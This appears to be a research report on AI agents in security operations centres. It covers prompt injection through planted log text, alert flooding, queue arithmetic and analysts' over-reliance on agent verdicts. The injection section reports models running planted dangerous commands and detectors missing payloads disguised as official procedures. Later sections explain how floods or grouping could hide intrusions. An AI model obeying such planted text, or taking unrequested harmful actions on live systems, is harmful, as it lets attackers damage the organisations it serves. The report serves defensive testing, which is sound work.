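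Noticing an attack doesn't always stop an agent from acting on it. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised a planted command as suspicious and removed the web address the command would have sent data to. It then tried to run the rest, which would have changed a setting on a live system if the test software had not intercepted it. For the two Claude models, how often this happened can't be worked out from the totals. Sonnet noticed the attack in 115 of 160 trials and ran dangerous commands in 31. Those add up to only 146, so there may have been no trial in which it did both. A tester should count the trials in which the agent both noticed the attack and acted on it.

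Planted text worked best when it looked official. GPT-4o refused a payload with an explicit override in all five trials, but followed another that cited a procedure number in all five. Devstral justified running a planted command by saying that the logs documented the resolution.

Telling agents not to execute fixes cut verbatim execution to below 2% in every model except Llama, and eliminated dangerous commands on the harmless records. This instruction is easy to add, but an agent that obeys it can no longer repair anything. Telling agents to apply fixes directly tended to have the opposite effect. On the six payloads that would let an attacker run code, GPT-4o ran them in 28 of 30 trials, up from 22, although Llama ran them in 19, down from 29. Neither Claude model ran any of the six under any instructions.

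The margins of error are wider than they would be for 160 independent trials, because the trials repeat only 32 payloads. Zero in 160 independent trials would be compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3%, and zero in 32 with a rate of up to 11%. Shah also identified dangerous commands by matching text patterns without validating them, so the broader counts are less certain than the verbatim ones.

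### What injection detectors missed

Several companies sell or give away detectors that scan text for prompt injections before a model reads it. The detectors missed nearly every attack in both studies.

| Detector | AIOpsDoom texts detected | LogJack payloads detected |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Prompt Shields | None | 1 of 32 |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 | None | Not tested |
| DataSentinel | 15% | Not tested |
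| Google's Model Armor | Not tested | None of 32 |
| ProtectAI's classifier | Not tested | 1 of 32 |

Amazon's Bedrock product does not inspect the results of an agent's tool calls at all, so it never examined the payloads.

The detectors in *LogJack* did recognise the same payloads when Shah removed the surrounding log format. Timestamps, service names and error codes apparently make a planted command look like normal operational text. A SOC could try scanning each log field separately, which neither study tested. I expect this to help more with planted commands than with false causes, because a wrong explanation of a server fault contains little that a detector could recognise as an attack in any format.

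### Tests of newer models

Anthropic's 2026 publications show real but uneven progress against prompt injection. Results for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models in LogJack, depended heavily on the setting. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attack attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, that figure would have approached 100% well before the 200th attempt, so the model must have consistently resisted some of the attacks.

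Later models did better on Anthropic's own tests:

- In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, Anthropic reported that resistance to injection in coding, computer use and browsing had improved more than any other part of its agent safety tests.
- Claude Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of injections hidden in data, according to the *System Card* (2026) from 1 September. But it accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5.
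- Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in its *System Card* (2026) from 22 September. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic added that the model is much less likely than other recent ones to take actions that are hard to reverse.

The finding about authorisation matters most for a SOC, because the cover stories in Canale's experiments included exactly such claims.

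Newer models are not always more resistant to injections. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking them, and criticises Anthropic for reporting this under a reassuring headline. A SOC therefore needs to repeat its tests whenever the vendor changes the model.

These results come mostly from tests of coding, computer use and browsing, where the attacker hides instructions in a file or web page. They are weak evidence of how an agent would respond to a false diagnosis in a server log. The 2026 models may well do better than GPT-4o on AIOpsDoom, but the published AIOpsDoom results include no model newer than GPT-4.1.

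### Permissions, approval and command checks

Neither models nor detectors reliably stop these attacks, so a SOC also has to limit what the agent can execute. Shah recommends three kinds of limit but did not measure how well they work.

| Limit | Against a planted command | Against a false cause |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions: the agent's account can perform only certain actions | Stops every action outside those permissions | Stops the same actions, but the agent can still recommend a harmful repair to a person |
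| Human approval: a person confirms each change | Works if the command looks out of place | Weaker, because the repair and its explanation look reasonable |
| Command checks: a program allows, holds or blocks each command | Stops recognisable dangers, such as changes to user rights | Can miss a harmful repair that looks like routine maintenance |

Permissions are the strongest protection because they work even if nobody recognises the attack. An agent that can only read logs can't change a system, whatever the logs contain. An instruction not to make changes is much weaker, as Llama's 30% shows. But an agent that responds to attacks needs some power to act, and a false cause can lead it to take a permitted action against the wrong target. If the agent may isolate machines, its permissions should exclude servers the organisation can't do without and cap how many machines it can isolate per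 hour.

How well human approval works as a safeguard depends on what the approver sees. In an AIOpsDoom case, a request containing only the agent's diagnosis and proposed command would hide how weak the evidence is, particularly if the agent had added true details. The approver also needs to see the original records behind the diagnosis and who could have written each field. If all the support for a repair comes from text that a stranger typed into a website, the approver has a good reason to refuse.

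For command checks, Shah suggests allowing commands that only read data, sending changes to a person, and blocking shell commands and changes to access rights. But a command doesn't reveal its purpose. AIOpsDoom's most successful remedy was a software downgrade, which administrators sometimes perform for good reasons. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes a related problem with agents that operate web pages through clicks and keystrokes, where it is hard to write a rule that separates safe actions from dangerous ones.

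Narrower tools make the checks easier to write. Instead of a general command line, the agent could have one tool that isolates a named machine and another that installs a named version of a program. A check could then refuse unapproved software sources and versions below a set minimum, which should stop two of AIOpsDoom's three remedies. Stopping the third, which weakens security settings, would require a list of settings that the agent may not change.

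### Tracing a whole investigation

If a test records only the final action, the tester can't tell whether the agent resisted the planted text or never read it. The tester should therefore follow each investigation from the first hypothesis to the proposed action.

1. Run the agent in an isolated copy of the system, where a program intercepts every command that would change something and returns a realistic reply. Score the first dangerous command separately, because everything after it depends partly on the invented reply.
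2. Prepare several versions of each incident: one with no planted text, one with ordinary text of the same length, one with a planted command, and one with a false cause and remedy. Include incidents with a real fault or attack as well as some where the planted errors are the only problem.
3. Add harmless controls that contain genuine repair notes, including notes on repairs that someone has already finished. An agent that repeats a finished repair is treating the log as a list of instructions.
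4. Record what the agent does at each stage below.
5. Repeat the test with each limit switched off in turn, to find out how much of the safety comes from the agent and how much from the limit.

| Stage | What to record | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | The causes the agent considers before it opens a planted record | It drops a well-supported cause after reading the planted text |
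| Searches chosen | What it looks up next, and in which source | It collects details that fit the planted cause but never tests it |
| Cause named | The evidence it cites, and who could have written that evidence | All the support comes from fields that outsiders can write to |
| Action proposed | The exact command and its target | The action differs from the one in the clean version |

Models don't always write down a hypothesis. The tester can ask for a one-line hypothesis before each search, but this may change the agent's behaviour, so the tester should leave the request out of some runs.

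In an invented example, a tester plants a record with a false cause in each of 100 incidents. The agent opens the record in 70 of them, names the false cause in 42, proposes the attacker's remedy in 35 and tries to carry it out in 14. A command check stops 9 of those 14 attempts, so 5 harmful commands get through.

Reporting only the final 5% would make the agent look much safer than it is, because the agent accepted the false cause in 60% of the incidents where it read the planted text. In 30 incidents it was safe only because it never opened the record, and a better search tool could remove that protection. The command check could also let all 14 commands through if the attacker switched to a remedy that the check treats as routine maintenance.

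## What happens when alerts arrive faster than they can be investigated?

No published test appears to report how a security agent's accuracy changes as alert volume rises. Tsegai and colleagues measured the time and cost of each investigation in ALERT-BENCH, but not during a surge. Elastic changes only the model between runs of its benchmark, so alert volume stays the same. Google says its triage agent has investigated more than 5 million alerts, according to TechInformed, but that total doesn't show how accurate the agent is during a surge. The best available evidence is the speed and cost of single investigations, vendors' documented limits, and research from around 2001 on attackers who flooded older detectors.

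### Four causes of a surge

| Cause | Typical pattern | What helps | Cost of a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attack | Many alerts about a few machines or accounts, often from several rules | Investigate the alerts together and look for the rare ones | If the SOC blames a faulty rule, the attack continues |
| Faulty rule | One rule fires on many unrelated machines, often just after someone changed it | Repair the rule, then recheck what it raised | If the SOC sees an attack, it may isolate healthy machines |
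| New source of activity | Alerts climb over weeks as people adopt a new tool | Write narrow exceptions for the tool's normal behaviour | A broad exception also covers an attacker who uses the tool |
| Deliberate flood | Alerts that are easy to trigger, often from varied addresses | Limit how much of the agent's time the flood can take | Discarding the excess may discard the attack it conceals |

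A real attack can fill the queue by itself. In ALERT-BENCH, nearly all the attack alerts came from web scanning, and two came from the attacker gaining administrator rights. An agent that handles alerts in order of arrival could work through a long series of scanning alerts before it reached those two.

A spike from a single product is weak evidence of a fault, as 3CX's customers discovered.

AI tools are a new source of alerts. Coding agents, for example, open command shells, read stored passwords and create network tunnels, much as an intruder would. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) describes a review of 16.9 million alerts, of which AI tools had set off about 73,000. Alerts from AI tools rose 685% between February and June 2026. Reviewers classed 94.1% of them as noise and 0.02%, or about 15 alerts, as real attacks. Because they made up only 0.43% of all alerts,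 their growth would not yet overload a SOC, but it could overwhelm an agent assigned only to developers' laptops.

### The flooding tools of 2001

Deliberate alert flooding is older than AI security agents. Around 2001, most network intrusion detectors compared each packet with a list of attack signatures, and the open-source detector Snort published its list. A program called Stick used that list to trigger false alarms, sending matching packets in random order from forged addresses. In *Fun with Packets*, Stick's author, Giovanni, described its target as the people who review alarms. An organisation hires enough staff for a normal load, so they can't find one real attack among 60,000 false ones.

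Tedesco and Aickelin recount in *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* that the FBI warned about the tool Stick in March 2001, before its release. On 8 March, Giovanni, writing as Cortez (2001), posted test results to a mailing list. In the tests, Stick triggered about 250 alarms a second. Snort used all of its machine's processing power and began to drop packets, and the commercial detector RealSecure failed within two seconds.

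Similar tools followed or were already in use, including Snot, IDSwakeup and Sneeze. Bailey (2001), in *Sneeze v 1.0 released*, offered Sneeze as a false-alarm generator that was easier to control. Mutz, Vigna and Kemmerer (2003) called these tools intrusion detection system (IDS) stimulators, and both testers and attackers used them. One user of the Snort mailing list ran Snot overnight, and Snort stopped when the machine could create no more files. Patton, Yurcik and Doss (2001) argued that suppressing false alarms becomes far harder once an attacker can produce them at will.

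Snort's developers responded in version 1.8 by tracking connections, so that the detector could ignore packets that didn't belong to an established one. An attacker then needed at least three packets per alarm and a machine on the monitored network that would reply. Tedesco and Aickelin point out that this can't cover every case, because some attacks need only one packet and some protocols have no connections to track.

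Stick's packets would probably achieve little against a modern detector. But an outsider can flood a security agent without forging packets, because ordinary requests for missing web pages also raise alerts. Sending these requests takes almost no effort, and the defender must then run a model to investigate each alert.

### The arithmetic of a queue

The number of investigations that must run at once equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average length of an investigation. With GPT-4.1, AIDA, the agent that Tsegai and colleagues designed to challenge its own verdicts, took 12.7 seconds, used 33,942 tokens and cost $0.109 per alert. If 10,000 alerts arrive in an hour, or 2.78 a second, about 35 investigations (2.78 × 12.7) must run at once. Investigating all 10,000 alerts would use 339 million tokens and cost $1,090.

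Suppose the SOC can run only 20 investigations at once. Each slot finishes about 283 alerts an hour, or about 5,670 in total, which leaves about 4,330 alerts waiting when the hour ends. Clearing them takes another 46 minutes if no new alerts arrive. If alerts keep arriving at 20,000 a day, or about 830 an hour, it takes 54 minutes.

If the agent takes alerts in the order they arrive, the wait grows steadily through the hour. An attack alert that arrives after 30 minutes waits 23 minutes, and one that arrives at the end waits 46 minutes. If all 10,000 arrive at once, the last waits about an hour and three quarters.

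These estimates are optimistic. The 12.7 seconds is an average from a test without a surge, and investigations would probably slow down if they competed for the same model and SIEM. Even 35 slots would leave no spare capacity for when alerts arrive unevenly.

The SIEM may also reach its limit before the model does. AIDA made 4.3 tool calls per alert on average, so 10,000 alerts would require 43,000 calls. In May 2026, a Google employee told the forum user alonm that customers of Google's SIEM should have a quota of 2,000 searches an hour, though alonm reported getting less. If every tool call counted as a search, a quota of 2,000 would cover about 465 AIDA investigations an hour.

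Analysts can also get more alerts than they can handle. At AIDA's false-alarm rate of 1.2%, 10,000 harmless alerts would produce about 120 false alarms. If those alerts arrive within an hour and an analyst needs 15 minutes for each false alarm, the surge creates about 30 hours of work. An agent that abstains needlessly would add more.

### What gives way

Some investigations fail because the alerts wait too long. According to Microsoft's documentation, a Security Copilot agent fails if its run exceeds 30 minutes, and high load is a possible cause. Microsoft recommends trying again. Software that retried automatically during a surge would add work to an overloaded system, though no published test measures how much.

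Other alerts are never investigated. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* says the agent takes 60 seconds on average to investigate an alert, has no investigation queue and doesn't automatically analyse alerts beyond its limit. Google Cloud's *Google Agentic SOC trial details* gives that limit as 5 or 10 automatic investigations an hour, depending on the customer's plan, during a free trial that ended in June 2026. Google now sells usage in units called Security Tokens. Google Cloud's *Google SecOps Agentic SOC Security Tokens pricing and billing* says some plans include a daily allotment, and a customer with no paid tokens can't start new investigations once it runs out. The allotment resets at midnight UTC, so an attacker might use it up with a flood of alerts in the morning and begin the real intrusion in the afternoon, though no source reports such an attack.

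A SIEM can also fail to create alerts. Elastic's *Troubleshoot detection rules* warns that some alerts are not created when a rule reaches its maximum number of alerts in one run. Elastic's draft documentation adds that the rule processes the remaining events in later runs, which suggests that some of those alerts are only delayed. The troubleshooting page also warns that alerts may be missing when a rule runs well behind schedule. Agents' searches might delay detection rules if they slowed the SIEM enough, but that too is untested.

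Investigations may become shallower. Resolve AI, which sells an agent for IT operations, sets default limits of 250 light triages an hour but only 30 deep investigations. The effect of these limits on accuracy isn't documented. ALERT-BENCH suggests that shallower investigations could miss more attacks. Direct-Prompt, the simplest design, used 85% fewer tokens per alert than AIDA but missed far more attacks.

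A SecurityWeek column predicts that teams that reach a spending limit during an incident will pay more, investigate less or skip low-priority alerts. This is an opinion unsupported by measurements, but the documented budgets make it plausible.

The most worrying hypothesis is that an agent may dismiss an attack because a failed search looks like an empty one. Microsoft documents a "Throttled" message when its agents exceed their capacity, and Google's SIEM returns error 429 when a program exceeds its search quota. If the software between the SIEM and the agent turns such an error into an empty list, the agent can't tell that the search failed. Agents in ALERT-BENCH often dismissed attacks after empty searches. No published experiment shows an overloaded SIEM causing wrong dismissals, but a tester can easily check for it by making one decisive search fail.

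### Fixed queries before the model

Elastic's own security team closes some alerts without using a model. Its workflow runs up to 16 fixed database queries on alerts that come with a network address, and closes the alert if any query shows that the address belongs to known company infrastructure. The workflow adds context from more than 20 data sources to the remaining alerts, and a narrow triage agent then reviews them, using about 50,000 tokens per alert. This agent can close an alert only if it is highly confident that the alert is a false positive. Otherwise the workflow opens a case and starts specialised agents, one of which has 120 seconds to finish its forensic work.

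Fixed queries behave the same way every time, and persuasive text can't change their results, but their conditions for closing an alert need close attention. One of Elastic's queries closes an alert if someone signed in from the same address in the past 24 hours and the login service rated the session low-risk. The published query doesn't check that the person who signed in also did what raised the alert. An intruder working from an employee's infected laptop would share the employee's address, so the employee's genuine login could cause the query to close an alert about the intruder.

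The chance of a wrong closure also grows with the number of queries, because a single match is enough to close an alert. If each of 16 queries wrongly matched 1% of attack alerts, independently of the others, together they would close about 15% of them. Elastic doesn't report a miss rate for these closures, but it tags each one with a reason, so a SOC that copies the design can run known attacks through all the queries and see which attacks each query closes.

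Queries also move some of the load onto the SIEM. At 16 queries per alert, 10,000 alerts could require 160,000 searches in an hour, before the workflow gathers context for the alerts that remain.

### Shorter reasoning

A model also works faster if it writes less. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes AIDR, a system built on this idea. The researchers had a language model write 10 to 15 reasoning steps for each training alert, estimated how strongly each step affected the probability of the right label, and kept the three to five steps that contributed most per token. They then trained small models on the shortened reasoning, each for one category of threat, and used a larger model to send each alert to the right small model.

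On a collection of 100,000 alerts from several kinds of tool, AIDR graded risk correctly 94.2% of the time, compared with 90.1% for a model that reasoned at length. AIDR took 2.31 seconds per alert, while the other model took 3.89. The paper says in different places that AIDR reduced token use by 29% and by 68%, and its main results table supports the smaller figure.

AIDR still missed 6.5% of high-risk and critical alerts, and it rated 9.8% of low-risk ones too high. At that second rate, a surge of 10,000 low-risk alerts would produce nearly 1,000 false alarms. On network traffic from another collection, which included unfamiliar attacks, its accuracy fell to 72.1% and it missed about 32% of the high-risk cases. Further training on 500 examples raised accuracy to 81.7%, but a SOC facing a new attack won't have 500 labelled examples in the first hour. AIDR also judges a fixed record without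 searching for more evidence, so its time of 2.31 seconds isn't comparable with AIDA's 12.7 seconds.

If an agent does search for evidence, cutting its review during a surge may be better than cutting the evidence it gathers. In the test of AIDA's roles, the Strategist alone missed no more attacks than the full system and used 82% fewer tokens per alert, though it raised a few more false alarms. A SOC could switch off the other two roles during a surge and accept the extra false alarms. However, the test was small and didn't include a surge.

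### What an attacker could hide in a group

Grouping related alerts can save far more time than shortening the agent's reasoning. If 10,000 alerts form 200 groups and the agent investigates one alert from each, it would finish in about two minutes with 20 slots. In *FinOps for SecOps*, Chaudhary and Jagadeesh (2026) recommend leaving the grouping to the SIEM, which does it faster and more cheaply than a language model.

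The alerts an agent reads may not represent the rest. Suppose an attacker sends hundreds of requests for missing pages and one more that exploits a flaw in the server. If the SIEM groups alerts by source address, they all land in one group. An agent that reads 5 of 150 alerts at random has a 3.3% chance of seeing the one for the exploit. Giovanni described the same trick in 2001, when a "noise maker" could disguise a search for machines with a particular backdoor as an ordinary port scan, so that the response team would trust the label and never look at the packets.

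Limits on group size could also help attackers. Microsoft's Sentinel SIEM allows at most 150 alerts in one incident and returns an error if someone tries to add another. Google SecOps allows at most 90 alerts in a case and removes any events beyond 500 from a single alert, according to Google Cloud's *Understand service limits for Google SecOps*. It starts a new case when one is full and doesn't reopen closed cases to add alerts, according to Google Cloud's *Configure alert grouping*. Hypothetically, an attacker could fill a case with noise, wait for the agent to close it, and then take the serious step. The resulting alert would appear in a new case, and the agent would have to search for the history itself.

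A related remedy is to limit how often similar alerts can pass. Tedesco and Aickelin used a token bucket, a rate limiter that in their test let through a burst of 20 alerts and then 2 a second. On a recorded flood from a hacking contest, it cut 300,741 alerts to 696. They warn that a single limit for all alerts can discard important ones, so they gave each step of a possible attack its own bucket and kept a count of the discarded alerts. Their experiment measured volume and speed, but not whether alerts about a real attack got through.

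Jain, in *Rate Limiting for Investigations [AI Agent]*, describes a customer's chat channel that received 846 alerts in 30 minutes. An IT-operations agent strained the system by trying to analyse them all. The vendor now allows at most three investigations of identical alerts per channel every 15 minutes. This limit could hide an attack if it defines "identical" too broadly. For example, if it ignores the username, a break-in to an administrator's account could look like a repeat of a hundred harmless logins. A safer design would always investigate an alert that brings a new user, machine or detection rule into the group.

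### What an attacker could hide in a low-priority queue

Chaudhary and Jagadeesh, who work at Google, also suggest restricting agents to the highest-priority alerts or automatically clearing low-priority noise. This saves money, but severity is a poor guide to some attacks. A login with a stolen password looks much like any other successful login and could raise the same alert. Tsegai and colleagues show an alert for a harmless login, which has a severity of 3 out of 15.

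A strict priority queue also lets an attacker choose which alerts wait. With 20 slots, AIDA would use all its capacity on a flood of 5,670 high-priority alerts an hour, and low-priority alerts would wait until the flood ended. An attacker could therefore delay the investigation of a real intrusion without disguising it, as long as its alerts ranked below the flood in the queue.

Reserving some capacity for low-priority alerts limits the damage. If 2 of the 20 slots always take these alerts at random, they investigate about 570 an hour. With 4,000 waiting, each has a 14% chance of being investigated within the hour. An intrusion that raised five of them would have a 53% chance of getting at least one investigated. Raising an alert's priority as it waits also helps, although in a long flood every waiting alert eventually reaches top priority.

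### A load test

A load test replays the same hidden attacks among growing numbers of other alerts. The tester can calculate the expected results in advance, assuming speed is the only problem. The table assumes AIDA's speed and cost, 20 slots, and a one-hour surge, after which the load returns to its normal 20,000 alerts a day.

| Volume | Alerts in the hour | Investigations needed at once | Cost | Time to clear the backlog afterwards |
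|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 833 | 3 | $91 | None |
| 5× | 4,167 | 15 | $454 | None |
| 20× | 16,667 | 59 | $1,817 | 2 hours 16 minutes |
| 100× | 83,333 | 294 | $9,083 | 16 hours 4 minutes |

If the agent slows down at 5×, something other than the number of slots is limiting it, such as a search quota.

1. **Hide the attacks.** Choose attack alerts from many separate intrusions, including ones that raise only one or two alerts, and spread them evenly through the hour. Alerts near the end will wait longest.
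2. **Build a surge of each kind.** Use a noisy real attack, a broken rule, a newly adopted tool and a deliberate flood. Vary the users, machines and addresses, because a hundred exact copies of each alert would make grouping look much better than it is. In the flood, copy the fields that would put the hidden attack in the same group as the noise.
3. **Keep the real limits.** Use an isolated copy of the SIEM with the production quotas, time limits and spending caps. Intercept any action that would change a system.
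4. **Repeat the largest test slowly.** Give the agent the 100× data again with enough time and capacity for every alert. If it still misses more attacks than at 1×, the extra records are confusing it or crowding the evidence out of its search results. If its accuracy recovers, the cause was a lack of capacity.
5. **Break one search.** Make the decisive search return a quota error in one version and an empty result in another, and compare the verdicts.

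The tester then plots four results against alert volume: the miss rate, the waiting time, the evidence gathered and the human workload. The tester reports the median waiting time and the slowest 5%, because an average can hide a few attacks that waited for hours. To measure evidence, the tester counts how many searches returned records, how many came back empty and how many failed. Human workload is the number of escalations and abstentions multiplied by the time analysts spend on each.

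The miss rate counts only attacks that the agent dismissed, so the tester has to separately report attacks that the agent never reached. In the example below, the SOC wants a verdict within an hour of each alert. The number of alerts investigated in time is calculated from the queue, and the dismissal figures are invented.

| Volume | Hidden attack alerts | Investigated within an hour | Of those, dismissed | Escalated in time |
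|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100 | 100 | 4 | 96 |
| 5× | 100 | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| 20× | 100 | 52 | 8 | 44 |
| 100× | 100 | 7 | 2 | 5 |

The share of attacks the agent escalated in time fell from 96% at normal volume to 5% at 100 times normal volume. A report that counted only dismissals within the hour would make the agent appear to improve, because those fell from 4 to 2. Among the alerts the agent investigated, the dismissal rate rose from 4% at normal volume to 15% at 20 times normal volume, which adding slots alone might not fix.

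## How do the agent's decisions compare with those of human analysts?

In a test reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), a Microsoft agent that triages phishing reports judged all 93 emails correctly. Professional analysts working without it missed about a fifth of the malicious ones. But when the researchers gave analysts false "safe" verdicts from the agent on malicious emails, the analysts missed 46% of those emails, compared with 17% for analysts who saw no verdict. An agent that is more accurate than analysts can therefore still make them more likely to miss the attacks it misjudges.

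Published figures often mix up three comparisons:

| Comparison | Question it answers | Common misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Agent against analyst | Which makes better decisions on the same alerts? | Taking agreement between them for accuracy |
| Analyst with the agent against analyst alone | Does the agent help the people who use it? | Taking the team's score for the agent's |
| Agent against past analyst decisions | How well does the agent predict what the SOC would have decided? | Taking the SOC's old mistakes for correct answers |

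### Agent against analyst

Bono's trial used 93 emails chosen at random from those that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Expert graders found 11 of them malicious. The 52 analysts who worked without the agent caught 79% of the malicious emails on average and flagged about 35% of the harmless ones.

The agent caught all 11 malicious emails, but with so few emails, its true catch rate could be as low as 76%. On larger samples, Microsoft measured the agent's precision and recall at about 80%. At that level, it would catch about as many malicious emails as the unaided analysts but raise fewer false alarms. The analysts came from outside Microsoft and didn't know what its ordinary email looks like, which may explain some of their false alarms. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, and tested it before its general release. The paper doesn't name the underlying model.

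Agents may compare less well with analysts on written work than on phishing triage, which ends in a yes-or-no verdict. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites a study with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which a model's unaided summaries often left out critical details or contained factual errors. Summaries that analysts and the model wrote together took the analysts less effort and were more readable.

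### Analysts with and without an agent

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) compared analysts using Dropzone AI's agent with analysts using only standard tools, Amazon's GuardDuty and Microsoft's Sentinel. The alliance, an industry body, randomly assigned 148 participants to the two groups in July and August 2025. Everyone investigated the same two simulated alerts, one about cloud storage access and one about failed logins. Dropzone AI, a corporate member of the alliance, supported the project, but the alliance says the company had no influence on the content.

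| Measure | Cloud storage alert | Failed login alert |
|---|---|---|
| Correct conclusion, with the agent | 97% | 85% |
| Correct conclusion, without it | 68% | 63% |
| Time saved with the agent | 45% | 61% |

These accuracy figures come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025). Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) reports 86% and 81% accuracy for analysts without the agent, which would reduce the gains from 29 and 22 percentage points to 11 and 4. The alliance's headline of "22–29%" greater accuracy matches the larger gains, although its 2025 press release swaps the alerts to which the two numbers apply.

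The alliance also scored each investigation against seven expected steps. From the first alert to the second, completeness fell by 29% without the agent and by 16% with it. The alliance attributes these declines to fatigue, but the second alert was a different task and may have been harder to investigate fully. Two investigations are also a poor measure of fatigue over an eight-hour shift.

Both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, even though one group was right much more often. Virtualization Review takes this as a sign that the agent did not create false assurance. The evidence is weak because over-reliance shows up mainly when the agent is wrong, and a study has to include such cases to measure it.

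Bono reports even larger gains. Analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, and their F1 score rose from 0.53 to 0.93. Bono estimated that 83% of the gain in speed came from a rule that analysts review only the emails the agent has flagged, while the agent closes the rest. The other 17% came from seeing the agent's verdicts and explanations. The estimate was made by applying the same rule to the results of a third group of 59 analysts, who received the emails in the agent's order without knowing that an agent was involved.

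The rule also explains much of the rise in F1. The agent had flagged no harmless emails in this collection, so analysts who reviewed only flagged emails could not raise a false alarm. When Bono assumed that the agent's precision and recall were 80% and that a fifth of emails were malicious, the speedup fell from 6.5 times to 3.1 times.

A smaller test shows how easily a badly designed comparison can exaggerate the time saved. Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, describe two researchers who worked as junior analysts in a university SOC. They handled eight real tickets, each once by hand and once with an agent running OpenAI's gpt-oss, and reported an average time saving of about 40%. The order mattered a great deal:

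| Order | Average time by hand | Average time with the agent | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand first | 15 min 54 s | 6 min 56 s | 56% |
| Agent first | 10 min 24 s | 9 min 59 s | 4% |

Anyone investigating a ticket for the second time already knew where to look. Comparing only first attempts gives a saving of 37%, but the two methods were then used on different tickets, four each. A larger trial should have different people handle each ticket with and without the agent.

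### When the agent wrongly says "safe"

Antipov (2026) reported in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, published on the Russian site SecurityLab in October, that analysts given a "safe" verdict by an AI missed three times as many attacks as analysts given no hint. The claim very probably comes from Bono's trial, in which the ratio was 2.7.

The agent had made no mistakes on the test emails, so Bono deliberately changed some of its verdicts. Ten malicious emails were given a "not malicious" verdict, each with the explanation for a similar harmless email. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message got the explanation for a genuine one. Five harmless emails were given a false "malicious" verdict. Each analyst's queue of 25 emails contained one false verdict of each kind. Analysts who used the agent knew that about 5% of its "not malicious" verdicts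 and 20% of its "malicious" ones were wrong.

| Type of email | Result measured | With the agent's verdict | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent right | Analyst caught it | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, agent right | Analyst cleared it | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, agent wrong | Analyst flagged it | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, agent wrong | Analyst missed it | 46% | 17% |

Analysts trusted the agent much more when it cleared an email than when it flagged one. Only the differences in the second and fourth rows are statistically significant. Liu and Gao similarly found that models auditing code checked false assurances less carefully than false alarms.

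The 46% and 17% are about 26 of 56 analysts and 9 of 52, so the true gap could be between about 12 and 46 percentage points. The order of the emails may also have contributed to the gap. Analysts with the agent saw the five flagged emails first, so the malicious email with the false "safe" verdict always came later, among harmless ones. Results from the analysts who saw the same order without verdicts could show how much the order mattered, but the published comparison omits them.

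Bono concludes that analysts add little by reviewing emails the agent has cleared, because they tend to agree with it. But the trial's figures also suggest that this review can help. Analysts who had seen the agent's false "safe" verdict still caught 54% of the malicious emails it had wrongly cleared, whereas closing those emails automatically would catch none. If the agent catches 80% of malicious emails and analysts confirm 88% of those, the two together catch 70% (0.80 × 0.88) when the rest are closed automatically. Having analysts review the rest would add 11 points (0.20 × 0.54), bringing the total to 81%, about the same as the 79% for analysts alone.

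That extra review would take up roughly three-quarters of the analysts' time, so a SOC might reasonably decide against it. But the trial doesn't show that automatic closure is harmless. One of its research questions was whether recall would stay within about 3 percentage points of that of manual work. With an 80% accurate agent and automatic closure, recall fell by an estimated 4 points, and the data is compatible with anything from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 8.

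Analysts may not realise how much the agent influences them. *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that 92% of 500 security professionals surveyed by Swimlane, which sells security automation, were confident that they could spot an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation. The respondents weren't the analysts in Bono's trial, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but a SOC shouldn't accept that kind of confidence as evidence that analysts will catch the agent's mistakes.

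Researchers have found weaker effects in some other fields. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. They also corrected 29 of their mistakes after correct advice. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the advice was right, while Bono's 46% counts only cases where the agent was wrong. Time pressure didn't change how often the pathologists abandoned correct judgements, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

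*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of over-reliance in nine studies and no evidence of it in four. Over-reliance was much weaker when the participants were experts doing tasks from their own work. Bono's participants were also professionals, with bonuses for speed and accuracy, so expertise evidently doesn't always stop people from trusting a false assurance.

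### Agent against past decisions: Elastic's 92%

Elastic reports that its triage agents' share of correct verdicts rose from 60% to 92% after it gave them more context, without changing the model. The added context included instructions written for each detection rule, details about the employee involved, and the outcomes of the past 30 days' cases under the same rule. A verdict counts as correct if it matches the reason Elastic's own analyst chose when closing the case.

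The 92% is therefore a rate of agreement, and it could rise without the agents getting better at recognising attacks. The agents are instructed to treat the analysts' past choices as the truth, which focuses them on what analysts usually decide. Elastic gives the example of a rule that fired 50 times, with 48 false positives. An agent that always answered "false positive" for that rule would agree with the analysts 96% of the time and miss the other two cases.

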